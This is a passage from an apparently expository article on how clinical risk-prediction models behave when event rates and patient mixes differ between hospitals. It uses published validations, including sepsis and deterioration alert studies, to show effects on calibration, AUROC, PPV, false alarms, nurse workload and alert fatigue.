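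A model for obstructive coronary artery disease (a severe narrowing of the heart's arteries) resembles the case of extreme predictions and covariate shift. According to Van Calster and colleagues (2019), 31% of the 5,677 patients in its development cohort had the disease. In *External validation and extension of a diagnostic model*, Edlinger, Wanitschek and colleagues (2017) applied the model to 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had the disease. The model predicted too much risk there, with a calibration intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, although the difference in event rates alone would suggest that it would predict too little. Its predictions ranged from almost 0% to almost 100%, while the observed frequencies ranged from about 5% to 75%.

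The 31% is also a doubtful baseline, because the development cohort combined different kinds of hospitals. In the high-prevalence hospitals that Edlinger and colleagues chose as comparable to their own, about 60% of patients had the disease, so Innsbruck's rate was low by comparison.

### Four cohorts with too little predicted risk

Underprediction is no proof of a higher event rate either. Four published validations report it, for quite different outcomes:

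- Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay*, predicted which patients would stay in hospital for more than 12 days after planned repair of an aneurysm in the abdominal aorta.
- Wilson, de Koning and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and External Validation of a Risk Index*, predicted kidney injury that requires dialysis or similar treatment within 14 days of major surgery, excluding heart surgery.
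- Kobes, Terpstra and colleagues (2023), in *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk*, took a pneumonia model from a trauma center in Memphis, Tennessee, and tested it in Utrecht.
- Archer, Koshiaris and colleagues (2022), in *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model for falls*, predicted falls leading to hospital admission or death within ten years, among people in England with raised blood pressure.

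| Validation | Development cohort | External cohort | Calibration in external cohort | AUROC in external cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 556 patients, 20.5% with event | 232 patients, 35.3% | Intercept 1.63, slope 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Wilson and colleagues | 92,114 patients, 0.6% | 709,086 patients, 0.4% | Intercept 1.12, slope 1.28 | 0.95 |
| Kobes and colleagues | 9,721 patients, 5.6% | 809 patients, 10.6% | 6.4% predicted, slope 0.63 | 0.83 |
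| Archer and colleagues | 1,772,600 patients, 3.5% | 3,805,366 patients, 5.4% | 1.84 observed events per predicted event | 0.83 |

The aortic repair cohort is the clearest case of a higher event rate, since both hospitals used the same 12-day limit. But its intercept of 1.63 (confidence interval 0.91 to 2.36) is not explained by label shift, which would produce an intercept of 0.75 because the event odds were 2.1 times those of the development cohort. At the same 30% cut-off, sensitivity fell from 91% to 73% and specificity rose from 94% to 97%, whereas label shift would have changed neither. Patients with long stays and those without both tended to get lower predictions than their counterparts in the development cohort.

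The model underestimated risk at practically every level, as one would expect if similar patients simply stayed longer in the second hospital. The two cohorts differed little in recorded characteristics apart from age, and the external patients were slightly younger, which lowers their predicted risk. Hu and colleagues suggest that the higher event rate may reflect differences in care around the operation, discharge policies or referral, unrecorded factors such as family support, or chance, because the cohort was small. The slope of 0.86 is compatible with 1, and with so large an intercept it does not mean that high predictions were too high.

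The event rate in Utrecht was nearly double that in Memphis. Kobes and colleagues think the most likely reason is that they counted all pneumonia acquired in the hospital, whereas the Memphis model predicted only pneumonia in patients on ventilators. Ventilator-associated pneumonia alone occurred in 6.2% of the Utrecht patients, close to the average prediction of 6.4%. This match may be partly luck, because the Memphis cases were confirmed by laboratory tests and the Utrecht cases were diagnosed on the treating doctor's judgment. The Utrecht patients were also older (median age 51 versus 35), and the model does not include age. Although the average prediction was too low, the slope of 0.63 shows that the highest predictions were too high, which the different outcome definition may or may not explain.

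Archer and colleagues describe the incidence of falls as similar in both datasets, so they find the model's underprediction of falls at ten years surprising. But the recorded share of people who fell was about one and a half times as high in the external cohort, and median follow-up was only slightly longer (6.7 years against 6.2). They suspect that the two databases record or code outcomes differently. Their one-year results support an explanation of this kind, because the model predicted about six times as many falls as occurred in that year, and a generally higher rate of falls cannot cause both overprediction at one year and underprediction at ten.

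The kidney cohort had a lower event rate than the development cohort, so a higher event rate can't explain its positive intercept. Wilson and colleagues say they obtained the intercept and slope by regressing the outcome on predicted risk, so 1.12 is probably the constant *a*, not the average error. In that case, the line crosses the diagonal at a predicted risk of about 1.8%, and the model predicted too much risk below that point, where most patients are, and too little above it. A predicted risk of 0.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 0.35%, and a predicted 10% to about 16%. If 1.12 is instead the average error, the model predicted only about a third of the cases that occurred. The researchers recalibrated the model to allow for differences in baseline risk and in the effects of the predictors, and they note that doctors' thresholds for starting kidney replacement may vary between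 regions and over time.

### What AUROC and calibration error can hide

A model can have a high AUROC and still predict the wrong risks, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Adding 1.85 to every patient's log-odds doesn't change the ranking, so AUROC is the same with or without that correction. The aortic model's AUROC was 0.96 in the cohort where it badly underestimated risk. The kidney model's AUROC rose from 0.89 in development to 0.95 in the external cohort, where its predictions needed recalibration. In the two-group example, AUROC falls only under covariate shift, when the predicted risks are right, so someone who used a drop in AUROC to find the hospital with wrong predictions would choose the wrong hospital.

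Van Calster and colleagues describe the opposite error, overestimated risk, in a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham had similar AUROCs (0.771 and 0.776) in a validation on 2 million people in the United Kingdom, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At a risk threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Studies that report only AUROC would miss this difference. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, notes that calibration is the performance measure most often missing from studies of machine-learning models across medicine.

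Expected calibration error, the measure that Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues used, detects a uniform shift but not its direction, because it averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk. It is 0.14 for the two-group model under label shift, which predicts 1% and 41% for patients whose true risks are 6% and 81%. It would also be 0.14 for a model that predicted 6% and 81% for patients whose true risks were 1% and 41%, although that model would overestimate risk as much as the first underestimates it. Van Amsterdam measured calibration in the simulations with a similar average of absolute differences, which gives the size of the diagnostic models' errors in a new setting but not their direction. The calibration intercept and a comparison of observed with predicted events both show the direction.

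## What happens to alerts and false alarms at an unchanged threshold

When the threshold stays the same, the number of alerts depends on how many patients with the event, and how many without it, score at or above it. Out of *N* patients:

- true alerts = *N* × event rate × sensitivity
- missed events = *N* × event rate × (1 − sensitivity)
- false alarms = *N* × (1 − event rate) × (1 − specificity)

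Adding the true alerts to the false alarms and rearranging shows how the total responds to the event rate:

alerts = *N* × [(1 − specificity) + event rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)]

If no patients had the event, the model would still flag a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Replacing one of these patients with a patient who has the event raises the chance of an alert from 1 − specificity to the sensitivity. The increase, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's index. It is 0 for a model no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. For the two-group model, it is 0.82 + 0.938 − 1 = 0.758.

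Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity do not change, so the formulas give the counts at any event rate. If the event rate rises from 5% to 25%, there are 200 more events per 1,000 patients, and alerts increase by about 152 (200 × 0.758), from 100 to 252. True alerts and missed events both increase fivefold. False alarms fall by about a fifth because only 750 patients do not have the event, down from 950.

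When the event is rare in both cohorts, the number of false alarms hardly changes. If the event rate rises from 1% to 5%, the number of patients without the event drops from 990 to 950 per 1,000, so false alarms decrease by 4% while true alerts increase fivefold. As long as most alerts are false, the PPV rises almost in proportion to the event rate, which follows from an approximation in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026). For example, a PPV of 2% at an event rate of 1% becomes nearly 10% at a rate of 5%.

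When the event rate is higher, an alert is more likely to be correct, but the absence of an alert is less reassuring. *Machine Learning Models for Glycemic Prediction*, a meta-analysis of models for people with diabetes, calculates both effects from the models' pooled accuracy. As the event rate rises from 5% to 15% to 30%, the probability of the event rises from about 17% to 41% to 62% after a positive prediction, and from 1.5% to 4.8% to 10.9% after a negative one.

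### One event rate, two sets of alerts

Under covariate shift the formulas still hold, but the old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply, so counting the patients in each risk group is easier. The second hospital has 600 high-risk patients at a risk of 41% and 400 low-risk patients at 1%, so it gets 600 alerts, of which 246 are true.

| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital, event rate 5% | Second hospital, 25% by label shift | Second hospital, 25% by covariate shift |
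|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 252 | 600 |
| True alerts | 41 | 205 | 246 |
| False alarms | 59 | 47 | 354 |
| Missed events | 9 | 45 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 82% | 82% | 98% |
| Specificity | 94% | 94% | 53% |
| PPV | 41% | 81% | 41% |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 1.85 | 0 |

Under label shift, staff get fewer false alarms than the first hospital did, even though every predicted risk is too low. They get six times as many as the first hospital under covariate shift, where every predicted risk is correct. A hospital that checked only calibration would therefore worry about the model under label shift and approve it under covariate shift.

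The 354 false alarms come from the patients' underlying risk, not from errors in the model. Each of the 600 patients has a 41% risk, so 59% of them will not have the event. The 10% threshold implies that up to nine false alarms are acceptable for each true one, and by that standard all 600 alerts are worthwhile. Neither the threshold nor the calibration plot shows whether the hospital has enough nurses to respond to them.

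Specificity falls to 53% even though the model scores each kind of patient as it did before. In the first hospital, 59 of the 950 patients without the event were in the high-risk group, compared with 354 of 750 in the second. These patients looked like patients about to have the event, and each did have a 41% chance of it.

The PPV stays at exactly 41% only because every patient who sets off an alert has the same risk. If a model is correct for every kind of patient, its PPV is the average risk of the patients above the threshold, which can rise or fall under covariate shift. Suppose a third hospital has 400 patients with a risk of 1%, 500 with a risk of 15% and 100 with a risk of 41%, and the model predicts all three risks correctly. The event rate is 12%, more than twice the first hospital's, but the PPV is only 19%, because 116 of the 600 patients above the 10% threshold have the event.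 The usual rule that PPV rises with prevalence doesn't apply here because it assumes fixed sensitivity and specificity.

### Mixtures of the two

A real cohort may differ from the development cohort in both ways. Suppose that a larger share of high-risk patients raises the event rate from 5% to 15%, and label shift then raises it to 25%. After the first step, 350 of every 1,000 patients are in the high-risk group, which gives a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 75.7%. The second step does not change either figure, so at an event rate of 25% there are 239 true alerts and 182 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The table shows other ways to divide the same total rise between the two shifts.

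| Event rate reached by covariate shift, before label shift raises it to 25% | Calibration intercept | Alerts per 1,000 | False alarms | Missed events | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (label shift only) | 1.85 | 252 | 47 | 45 | 81% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 341 | 111 | 19 | 68% |
| 15% | 0.64 | 421 | 182 | 11 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.29 | 506 | 263 | 7 | 48% |
| 25% (covariate shift only) | 0 | 600 | 354 | 4 | 41% |

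Better calibration comes with more false alarms. Even a small departure from pure label shift can also eliminate the reduction in false alarms. If covariate shift accounts for just the first part of the rise in event rate, from 5% to just over 6%, false alarms return to the first hospital's level of 59. A 1.7-percentage-point fall in specificity at the second hospital has the same effect, and the associations that Usher-Smith and colleagues collected would imply a fall of 2 to 10 points. It would therefore be unwise to promise staff fewer false alarms based on the label-shift formula.

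If patients' risks rise while the mix of patients stays the same, the number of alerts does not change, because a frozen model's alerts depend only on the patients' recorded data. A hospital therefore could not detect the change by watching only its alert volume. For example, tripling every patient's odds of an event in the first hospital would raise its event rate to 9.4%. There would still be 100 alerts, but true alerts would rise from 41 to 68 and missed events from 9 to 26.

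### Missed and overtreated patients in tuberculosis testing

Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats (2012), in *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, applied the same arithmetic to two blood tests for latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease. QuantiFERON-TB Gold In-Tube has a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 99%, and T-SPOT.*TB* has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 86%. These figures differ mainly because the manufacturers set different cut-offs for a positive result, so switching from QuantiFERON to T-SPOT resembles lowering an alert threshold.

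Bentley and colleagues assumed that each test performs equally well everywhere and used World Health Organization estimates of prevalence in five countries. For the countries with the lowest and highest prevalence, their inputs give these numbers:

| Per 100,000 people tested | United States, prevalence 4.7% | Ivory Coast, prevalence 54.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Infections missed by QuantiFERON | 893 | 10,378 |
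| False positives from QuantiFERON | 953 | 454 |
| Infections missed by T-SPOT | 564 | 6,554 |
| False positives from T-SPOT | 13,342 | 6,353 |

In the United States, QuantiFERON produces almost equal numbers of missed infections and false positives, and people with false positives may be treated for an infection they do not have. In the Ivory Coast, it misses about 23 infections for every false positive. Switching to T-SPOT finds 329 more infections in the United States but adds 12,389 false positives, or 37.7 for each additional infection found. That ratio is 4.6 in Mexico, where prevalence is 28.8%, and 1.5 in the Ivory Coast. Bentley and colleagues therefore argue that health authorities should choose tests and cut-offs locally.

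They also conclude that, whatever a test's sensitivity and specificity, prevalence determines the absolute numbers of missed cases and overtreated people. This is true if sensitivity and specificity are the same in every setting, an assumption they call somewhat artificial. They note that both depend on factors such as age, suppressed immunity and exposure to related bacteria, which differ between countries. Without the assumption, prevalence alone does not determine these numbers. At an event rate of 25%, for example, the two-group model misses 45 events per 1,000 patients under label shift and 4 under covariate shift.

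### Metrics that change when the model does not

Many performance measures combine results from patients with the event and patients without it, so they change with the ratio between the two groups. *Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of PPV and sensitivity. Researchers often estimate the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) as *average precision*, "precision" being another word for PPV. For the two-group model, these measures are:

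| | First hospital, 5% | Label shift, 25% | Covariate shift, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 41% | 81% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 93% | 91% | 64% |
| F1 score | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Average precision | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Under label shift, the model separates patients exactly as well as before, but its PPV and average precision double. Part of this rise would occur without a model, because a system that alerted staff about every patient would have a PPV equal to the event rate, which rises from 5% to 25%. Compared with that baseline, the two-group model's PPV is 8.2 times as high in the first hospital but only 3.3 times as high in the second. For accuracy, the baseline is a system that never issues an alert, which would be right about 95% of patients in the first hospital, compared with 93% for the model.

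Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, constructed an example with ten score levels instead of two. Both of their cohorts contain 100 positive cases with the same scores, but one has 100 negative cases (50% prevalence) and the other has 1,900 (5% prevalence), with scores distributed in the same proportions. The AUROC is 0.934 in both. At the same threshold, the PPV is 94.4% at 50% prevalence and 47.2% at 5%. Average precision is 0.918 at 50% prevalence and 0.463 at 5%.

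A rise in prevalence can also improve some performance measures while worsening others. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an algorithm with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. When prevalence rises from 50% to 90%, its PPV rises from 82% to 98%, accuracy from 85% to 89% and F1 score from 0.86 to 0.94. But its negative predictive value (the share of patients without an alert who do not have the condition) falls from 89% to 47%, and its Matthews correlation coefficient (the correlation between predicted and actual classes) falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A researcher could therefore report either an improvement or a decline, depending on the measure chosen. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) finds that balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and likelihood ratios do not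 change with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity are fixed.

The effect is also large in real images. For *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues trained neural networks for 30 medical classification tasks, including endoscopy, X-ray and microscopy. They tested each network on a balanced set of images and then on sets in which the most common class had up to ten times as many images as the rarest. Without recalibration, accuracy differed between the two tests by up to 0.18, the Matthews coefficient by up to 0.32 and F1 by up to 0.46. AUROC and balanced accuracy remained reliable. The researchers created the imbalance by sampling, so label shift held by construction. The experiment therefore shows how much the measures can change, but not how often real hospitals differ in this way.

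Studies often use the PPV formula to project a model's performance into another setting. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* does this for a model that had a PPV of 93% in a cohort where 48.1% of patients had myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. It projects a PPV of 43% for general hematology outpatients, assuming a prevalence of 5% and the same sensitivity (88.5%) and specificity (93.9%). This is a far better estimate than the original 93%, but the assumption that specificity stays the same is doubtful. The model was developed to tell myeloma from conditions that resemble it, and ordinary outpatients may be easier to rule out, in which case 43% is too low.

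Projections toward higher-risk groups may instead overestimate PPV. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* gives a PPV of about 50% to 61% for unselected emergency patients and a higher PPV for groups in which 35% to 37% have a bleed, such as trauma patients and older people who have fallen. If scans from these groups more often show other abnormalities that the software mistakes for bleeding, specificity will be lower and PPV will rise less than the formula predicts.

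Ignoring prevalence can cause a large error in expected PPV, which the formula can mostly correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) examines a non-medical detector whose PPV averaged 95.5% in two datasets where most or all items were true cases. In a third dataset, where 10.5% of items were true cases, its PPV was 18.3%, and the formula predicted 17.7%. However, that prediction used the sensitivity measured in the third dataset, and a hospital would not know the sensitivity in a new cohort before collecting outcomes there.

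PPV is still useful, because a nurse deciding how quickly to respond to an alert needs to know the local PPV. Godau and colleagues acknowledge that measures that depend on prevalence can reflect clinical interests better than those that do not. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) concludes that whether AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is desirable depends on the context. However, a higher PPV in a new cohort should not be read as evidence of a better model. To compare two models by PPV or AUPRC, researchers need to run both on the same patients.

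Even then, a summary score does not show the number of alerts. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on software that detects early esophageal cancer, points out that when nearly all patients are healthy, a low false-positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms, and that neither AUROC nor AUPRC shows this burden. The two-group model's average precision is slightly higher under covariate shift than in the first hospital (0.41 against 0.35), even though it produces six times as many false alarms.

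## From risk scores to staff workload

The alert counts so far are based on one score per patient, but a hospital system scores the same patient repeatedly. One deterioration index used in US hospitals runs every 15 minutes for every inpatient, according to *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*. That is 96 scores per patient-day, any of which can cross the threshold. The number of alerts therefore also depends on how often the system scores patients, how long they stay, and how long it suppresses further alerts for a patient after an alert (the silencing period). Whether an alert counts as true depends on the prediction window, the time within which the event must occur.

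### Patients, stays and predictions

As in Dutta and colleagues' sepsis study, the event rate is much lower per prediction than per patient, by an amount that depends on the prediction window and the length of stay. Suppose the first hospital's 1,000 patients each stay four days, and the model scores them hourly with a 12-hour prediction window. The model makes 96,000 predictions. Each of the 50 events has 12 predictions in the 12 hours before it, so the event rate is 600 in 96,000, or 0.6% of predictions, compared with 5% of patients. A 24-hour window would double the rate per prediction. Scoring every 15 minutes would leave that rate unchanged, because there would be four times as many predictions both with and without an event in the window, but the system would have four times as many chances to alert.

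Now suppose patients in the second hospital, where the event rate is 25%, are sicker and stay eight days. The event rate per prediction is 3,000 in 192,000, or 1.6%. The event is five times as common per patient as in the first hospital but only 2.5 times as common per prediction.

False alarms can rise per patient while falling per patient-day. Per 1,000 patients, those without the event spend 3,800 days in the first hospital and 6,000 in the second. If they set off false alarms at the same daily rate in both hospitals, the second has 58% more false alarms per patient but 21% fewer per patient-day. This calculation leaves out alerts that come too early for patients who do have the event. The figure per patient-day is the relevant one for a ward with a fixed number of occupied beds.

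Longer stays also lower the specificity of a model when researchers count stays. If a patient has a 2% chance of a false alarm in each 12-hour shift, independently of other shifts, the chance of at least one is 8% over two days and 28% over eight. Specificity per stay would fall from 92% to 72%, although neither the model nor the patient's daily risk of a false alarm had changed. (Successive scores for the same patient tend to be similar, so the real drop would be smaller.)

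### One sepsis model counted two ways

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, measured how much a model's results depend on whether they are calculated by patient or by prediction. They tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local retraining, on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays. The model produced a score every 15 minutes, and a score of 25 or more out of 100 counted as an alert. Clinicians did not see the scores.

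To count by stay, the researchers took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay if the patient did not have sepsis. To count by prediction, each hour they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight.

| | By stay | By prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
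| False alarms per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The count by stay relies on hindsight because it excludes any alert for a patient with sepsis that came more than eight hours before onset, although a nurse would have had to deal with it. The difference in length of stay also makes the count look better. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm, while the median stay with sepsis was 6.8 days. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, so an alert later in a long stay was rarely correct.

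The gap between AUROC by stay and AUROC by prediction is unusually wide. A validation in four hospital systems, which Tuttle and colleagues cite, found 0.82 to 0.92 by stay and 0.75 to 0.85 by prediction. The gap may be wider here partly because Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate AUROCs for each hour since admission. That average doesn't reflect a model's ability to rank new arrivals, who are at the highest risk, above patients who have been in the hospital for days.

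Their results by age, counted per stay, show how the same model and threshold perform at very different event rates. The false alarms in the last column are calculated from the reported event rates and specificities.

| Age | Event rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | False alarms per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% | 8 |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% | 87 |
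| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% | 299 |

The event rate is ten times as high in the oldest group as in the youngest, yet the PPV is lower. Under label shift, the model's accuracy in the youngest group would imply a PPV of about 77% in the oldest. Older patients have more abnormal vital signs and laboratory results whether or not they develop sepsis, and they may also stay longer, which would add to their false alarms.

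### What a silencing period does

Silencing a model after each alert reduces repeated alerts, but it can also suppress a more important later one. When Tuttle and colleagues silenced the model for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which is close to chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, block alerts closer to onset. The harm to patients may be smaller than this drop implies if the early alert had already led staff to watch them more closely.

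Silencing an alert may also depend on what staff do. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* describes a children's intensive care unit where the sepsis alert kept returning unless the nurse completed a screening form exactly as designed. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

A curve of alerts per patient-day against the share of events caught is the most useful way to show the trade-off. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026) plots such curves for P-WIN, a warning index that predicts resuscitation, unplanned intubation and similar emergencies in a pediatric intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The researchers built it on admissions from 2014 to 2020 and tested it on 6,929 admissions from 2021 and 2022. They simulated scores every 1, 2 or 12 hours,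 with silencing periods of 0, 12 or 24 hours, and varied the threshold. An event counted as caught if an alert came in the preceding 24 hours.

A 12-hour silencing period has no effect when scores are calculated every 12 hours. With hourly scores and the same silencing period, catching 80% of events took 0.20 alerts per patient-day, or about ten per 12-hour shift in a 100-bed unit. Lowering the threshold brings diminishing returns. P-WIN caught 38% of events at 0.03 alerts per patient-day and 66% at 0.10. The unit's existing rule-based tool caught 38% at 0.10.

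The curves show how much the choice of unit can change the apparent workload. They do not show the effect of a higher event rate, because the rate in the external cohort was about the same as in the development cohort (6% of patients). In the external cohort, an event occurred in 6% of patients and 4% of admissions, and there were 0.8 events per 100 patient-days. To measure discrimination, Mehta and colleagues used one time point before each event and one random time point from each admission without an event, which gave an event rate of 7%. At 80% sensitivity, the number needed to evaluate in that sample was 1.6 two hours before the event and 2.4 twelve hours before. In the simulation with hourly scores, it was 9.3 when counted by admission, which leaves out repeated alerts during the same admission. At 0.20 alerts per patient-day, the cohort's 60,251 patient-days would produce about 12,000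 alerts for some 400 events caught, or 30 alerts per event caught.

### A US model in Berlin

In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, a public US intensive care database, to 40,132 stays in eight Berlin intensive care units without retraining it. The sepsis event rate was higher in the Berlin cohort. Every hour, the model estimated the risk of sepsis within the next six hours.

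| | US data | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate (share of stays) | 5.6% | 10.3% |
| AUROC by prediction | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Alarms per patient-hour, patients with sepsis | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Alarms per patient-hour, patients without sepsis | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Same with 4-hour silencing, patients with sepsis | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Same with 4-hour silencing, patients without sepsis | 0.06 | 0.14 |

All the alarm rates are at 80% sensitivity. Reaching that sensitivity in both datasets meant fitting the threshold to each one, so the model was tested with everything frozen except the threshold.

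The higher event rate explains very little of the extra burden. The US average, weighted by the number of stays, was 0.28 alarms per patient-hour before silencing. With the US alarm rates and Berlin's share of sepsis patients, the average would be 0.30, but the actual Berlin average was 0.57. Almost all of the increase came from patients without sepsis, whom the model could no longer distinguish from those with sepsis. Do and colleagues list possible reasons, including differences in patients, laboratory test timing and documentation. They also had to define sepsis differently in Berlin, where they had no microbiology data and inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

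The Berlin data show that differences in length of stay can also make a model look worse. Do and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score, and patients without sepsis were observed for longer than patients with it, so they had more chances of a high score. Matching the observation periods raised the AUROC by 0.08. In Boston, patients without sepsis had shorter stays, so the bias probably made the model look better.

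### Minutes per alert

The staff time that alerts take is:

staff hours = patient-days × alerts per patient-day × minutes per alert / 60

The last term is the least certain, partly because studies measure different tasks. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, cite a health system where 53,106 pop-up alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about 5 seconds each. The median time to acknowledge an alert about sinusitis treatment was 7 seconds in *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing*. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, clinicians spent about 50 seconds per encounter completing an alert, and at least as long postponing one.

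These are times at a screen. A deterioration or sepsis alert asks someone to assess a patient. The protocol in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* gives the nurse 5 minutes for a preliminary assessment after an electronic alert and the core team 15 minutes to reach the bedside. Five minutes is a target rather than a measurement, but it is a reasonable figure for a first look. Applied to the three cohorts, it gives:

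| Cohort and alert rule | Event rate | Alerts per day | Nurse hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues: three hospitals, one alert per flagged stay | 3.3% of stays | 58 | 4.9 |
| Mehta and colleagues: 100 beds, 12-hour silencing | 4% of admissions | 20 | 1.7 |
| Do and colleagues: 20 US patients without sepsis, 4-hour silencing | 5.6% of stays | 29 | 2.4 |
| Do and colleagues: 20 Berlin patients without sepsis, 4-hour silencing | 10.3% of stays | 67 | 5.6 |

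For Berlin, 20 patients × 24 hours × 0.14 alarms per patient-hour gives 67 alarms a day. At 5 minutes per alarm to assess the patient, these would take 5.6 hours of nurses' time, compared with under 6 minutes if each alarm needed only a 5-second click. A hospital that budgeted for clicks when its nurses had to assess patients would underestimate the work by a factor of 60.

In the two-group example, with one score per patient and 5 minutes per alert, staff in the first hospital spend 8 hours on assessment per 1,000 patients. In the second hospital, where the event rate is 25% under either shift, they spend 21 hours under label shift and 50 under covariate shift. These hours cover only the initial assessment. True alerts also lead to treatment, and the second hospital has five to six times as many of them under either shift.

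The total also depends on who responds to the alerts. WellSpan Health, a US hospital group, sends sepsis alerts to a central team of remote nurses. The group reported that this team needed fewer than half as many staff as on-site response teams, according to AHRQ's *Remote Response Team and Customized Alert Settings Help Improve Management of Sepsis* (2023). Any such team needs spare capacity for surges. EHRIntelligence reported that sepsis alerts rose 43% early in the covid-19 pandemic.

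### Do staff stop responding?

Staff who receive too many alerts may answer them late or not at all, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), the largest study here, analyzed about 1.3 million reminders on matters such as vaccines and screening, sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. Acceptance of new reminders did not fall over time, and the number of patients clinicians saw made no difference.

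These associations come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and some evidence conflicts with them. In the same data, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relation across studies between the volume of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Vaccine reminders are also very different from warnings that a patient may be about to collapse.

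Bedside alarms are closer to that situation. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on the ward required no action. The researchers timed how long nurses outside the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

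| Non-actionable alarms in previous 2 hours | Modeled response time, intensive care | Modeled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The sample was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. On the ward, the median observed response time was shortest after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes, compared with 9.8 after fewer than 30), and the delay appeared only among the slower responses. The study is therefore evidence of alert fatigue but does not establish it.

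When the event rate rises, it matters a great deal whether staff respond to the number of alerts or to the share that are true, because label shift raises the PPV while covariate shift may raise only the number of alerts. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments, including *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), as evidence that people quickly learn to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly. People do not adjust fully, however. Participants in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment. A later video study of 38 nurses, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, found that nurses responded faster if they had already answered an alarm that needed intervention. This fits the idea that true alarms sustain attention, though nurses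 may also hurry because they know the patient is unstable.

Evidence that fewer alerts would restore attention is weaker still. When a hospital removed about 13,000 non-critical prescription alerts a month, prescribing did not change significantly, according to *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*. The removed alerts apparently had little effect, which is a good reason to remove them, but the result does not show that physicians read the remaining ones more carefully. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review by Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, is based on only 13 articles.

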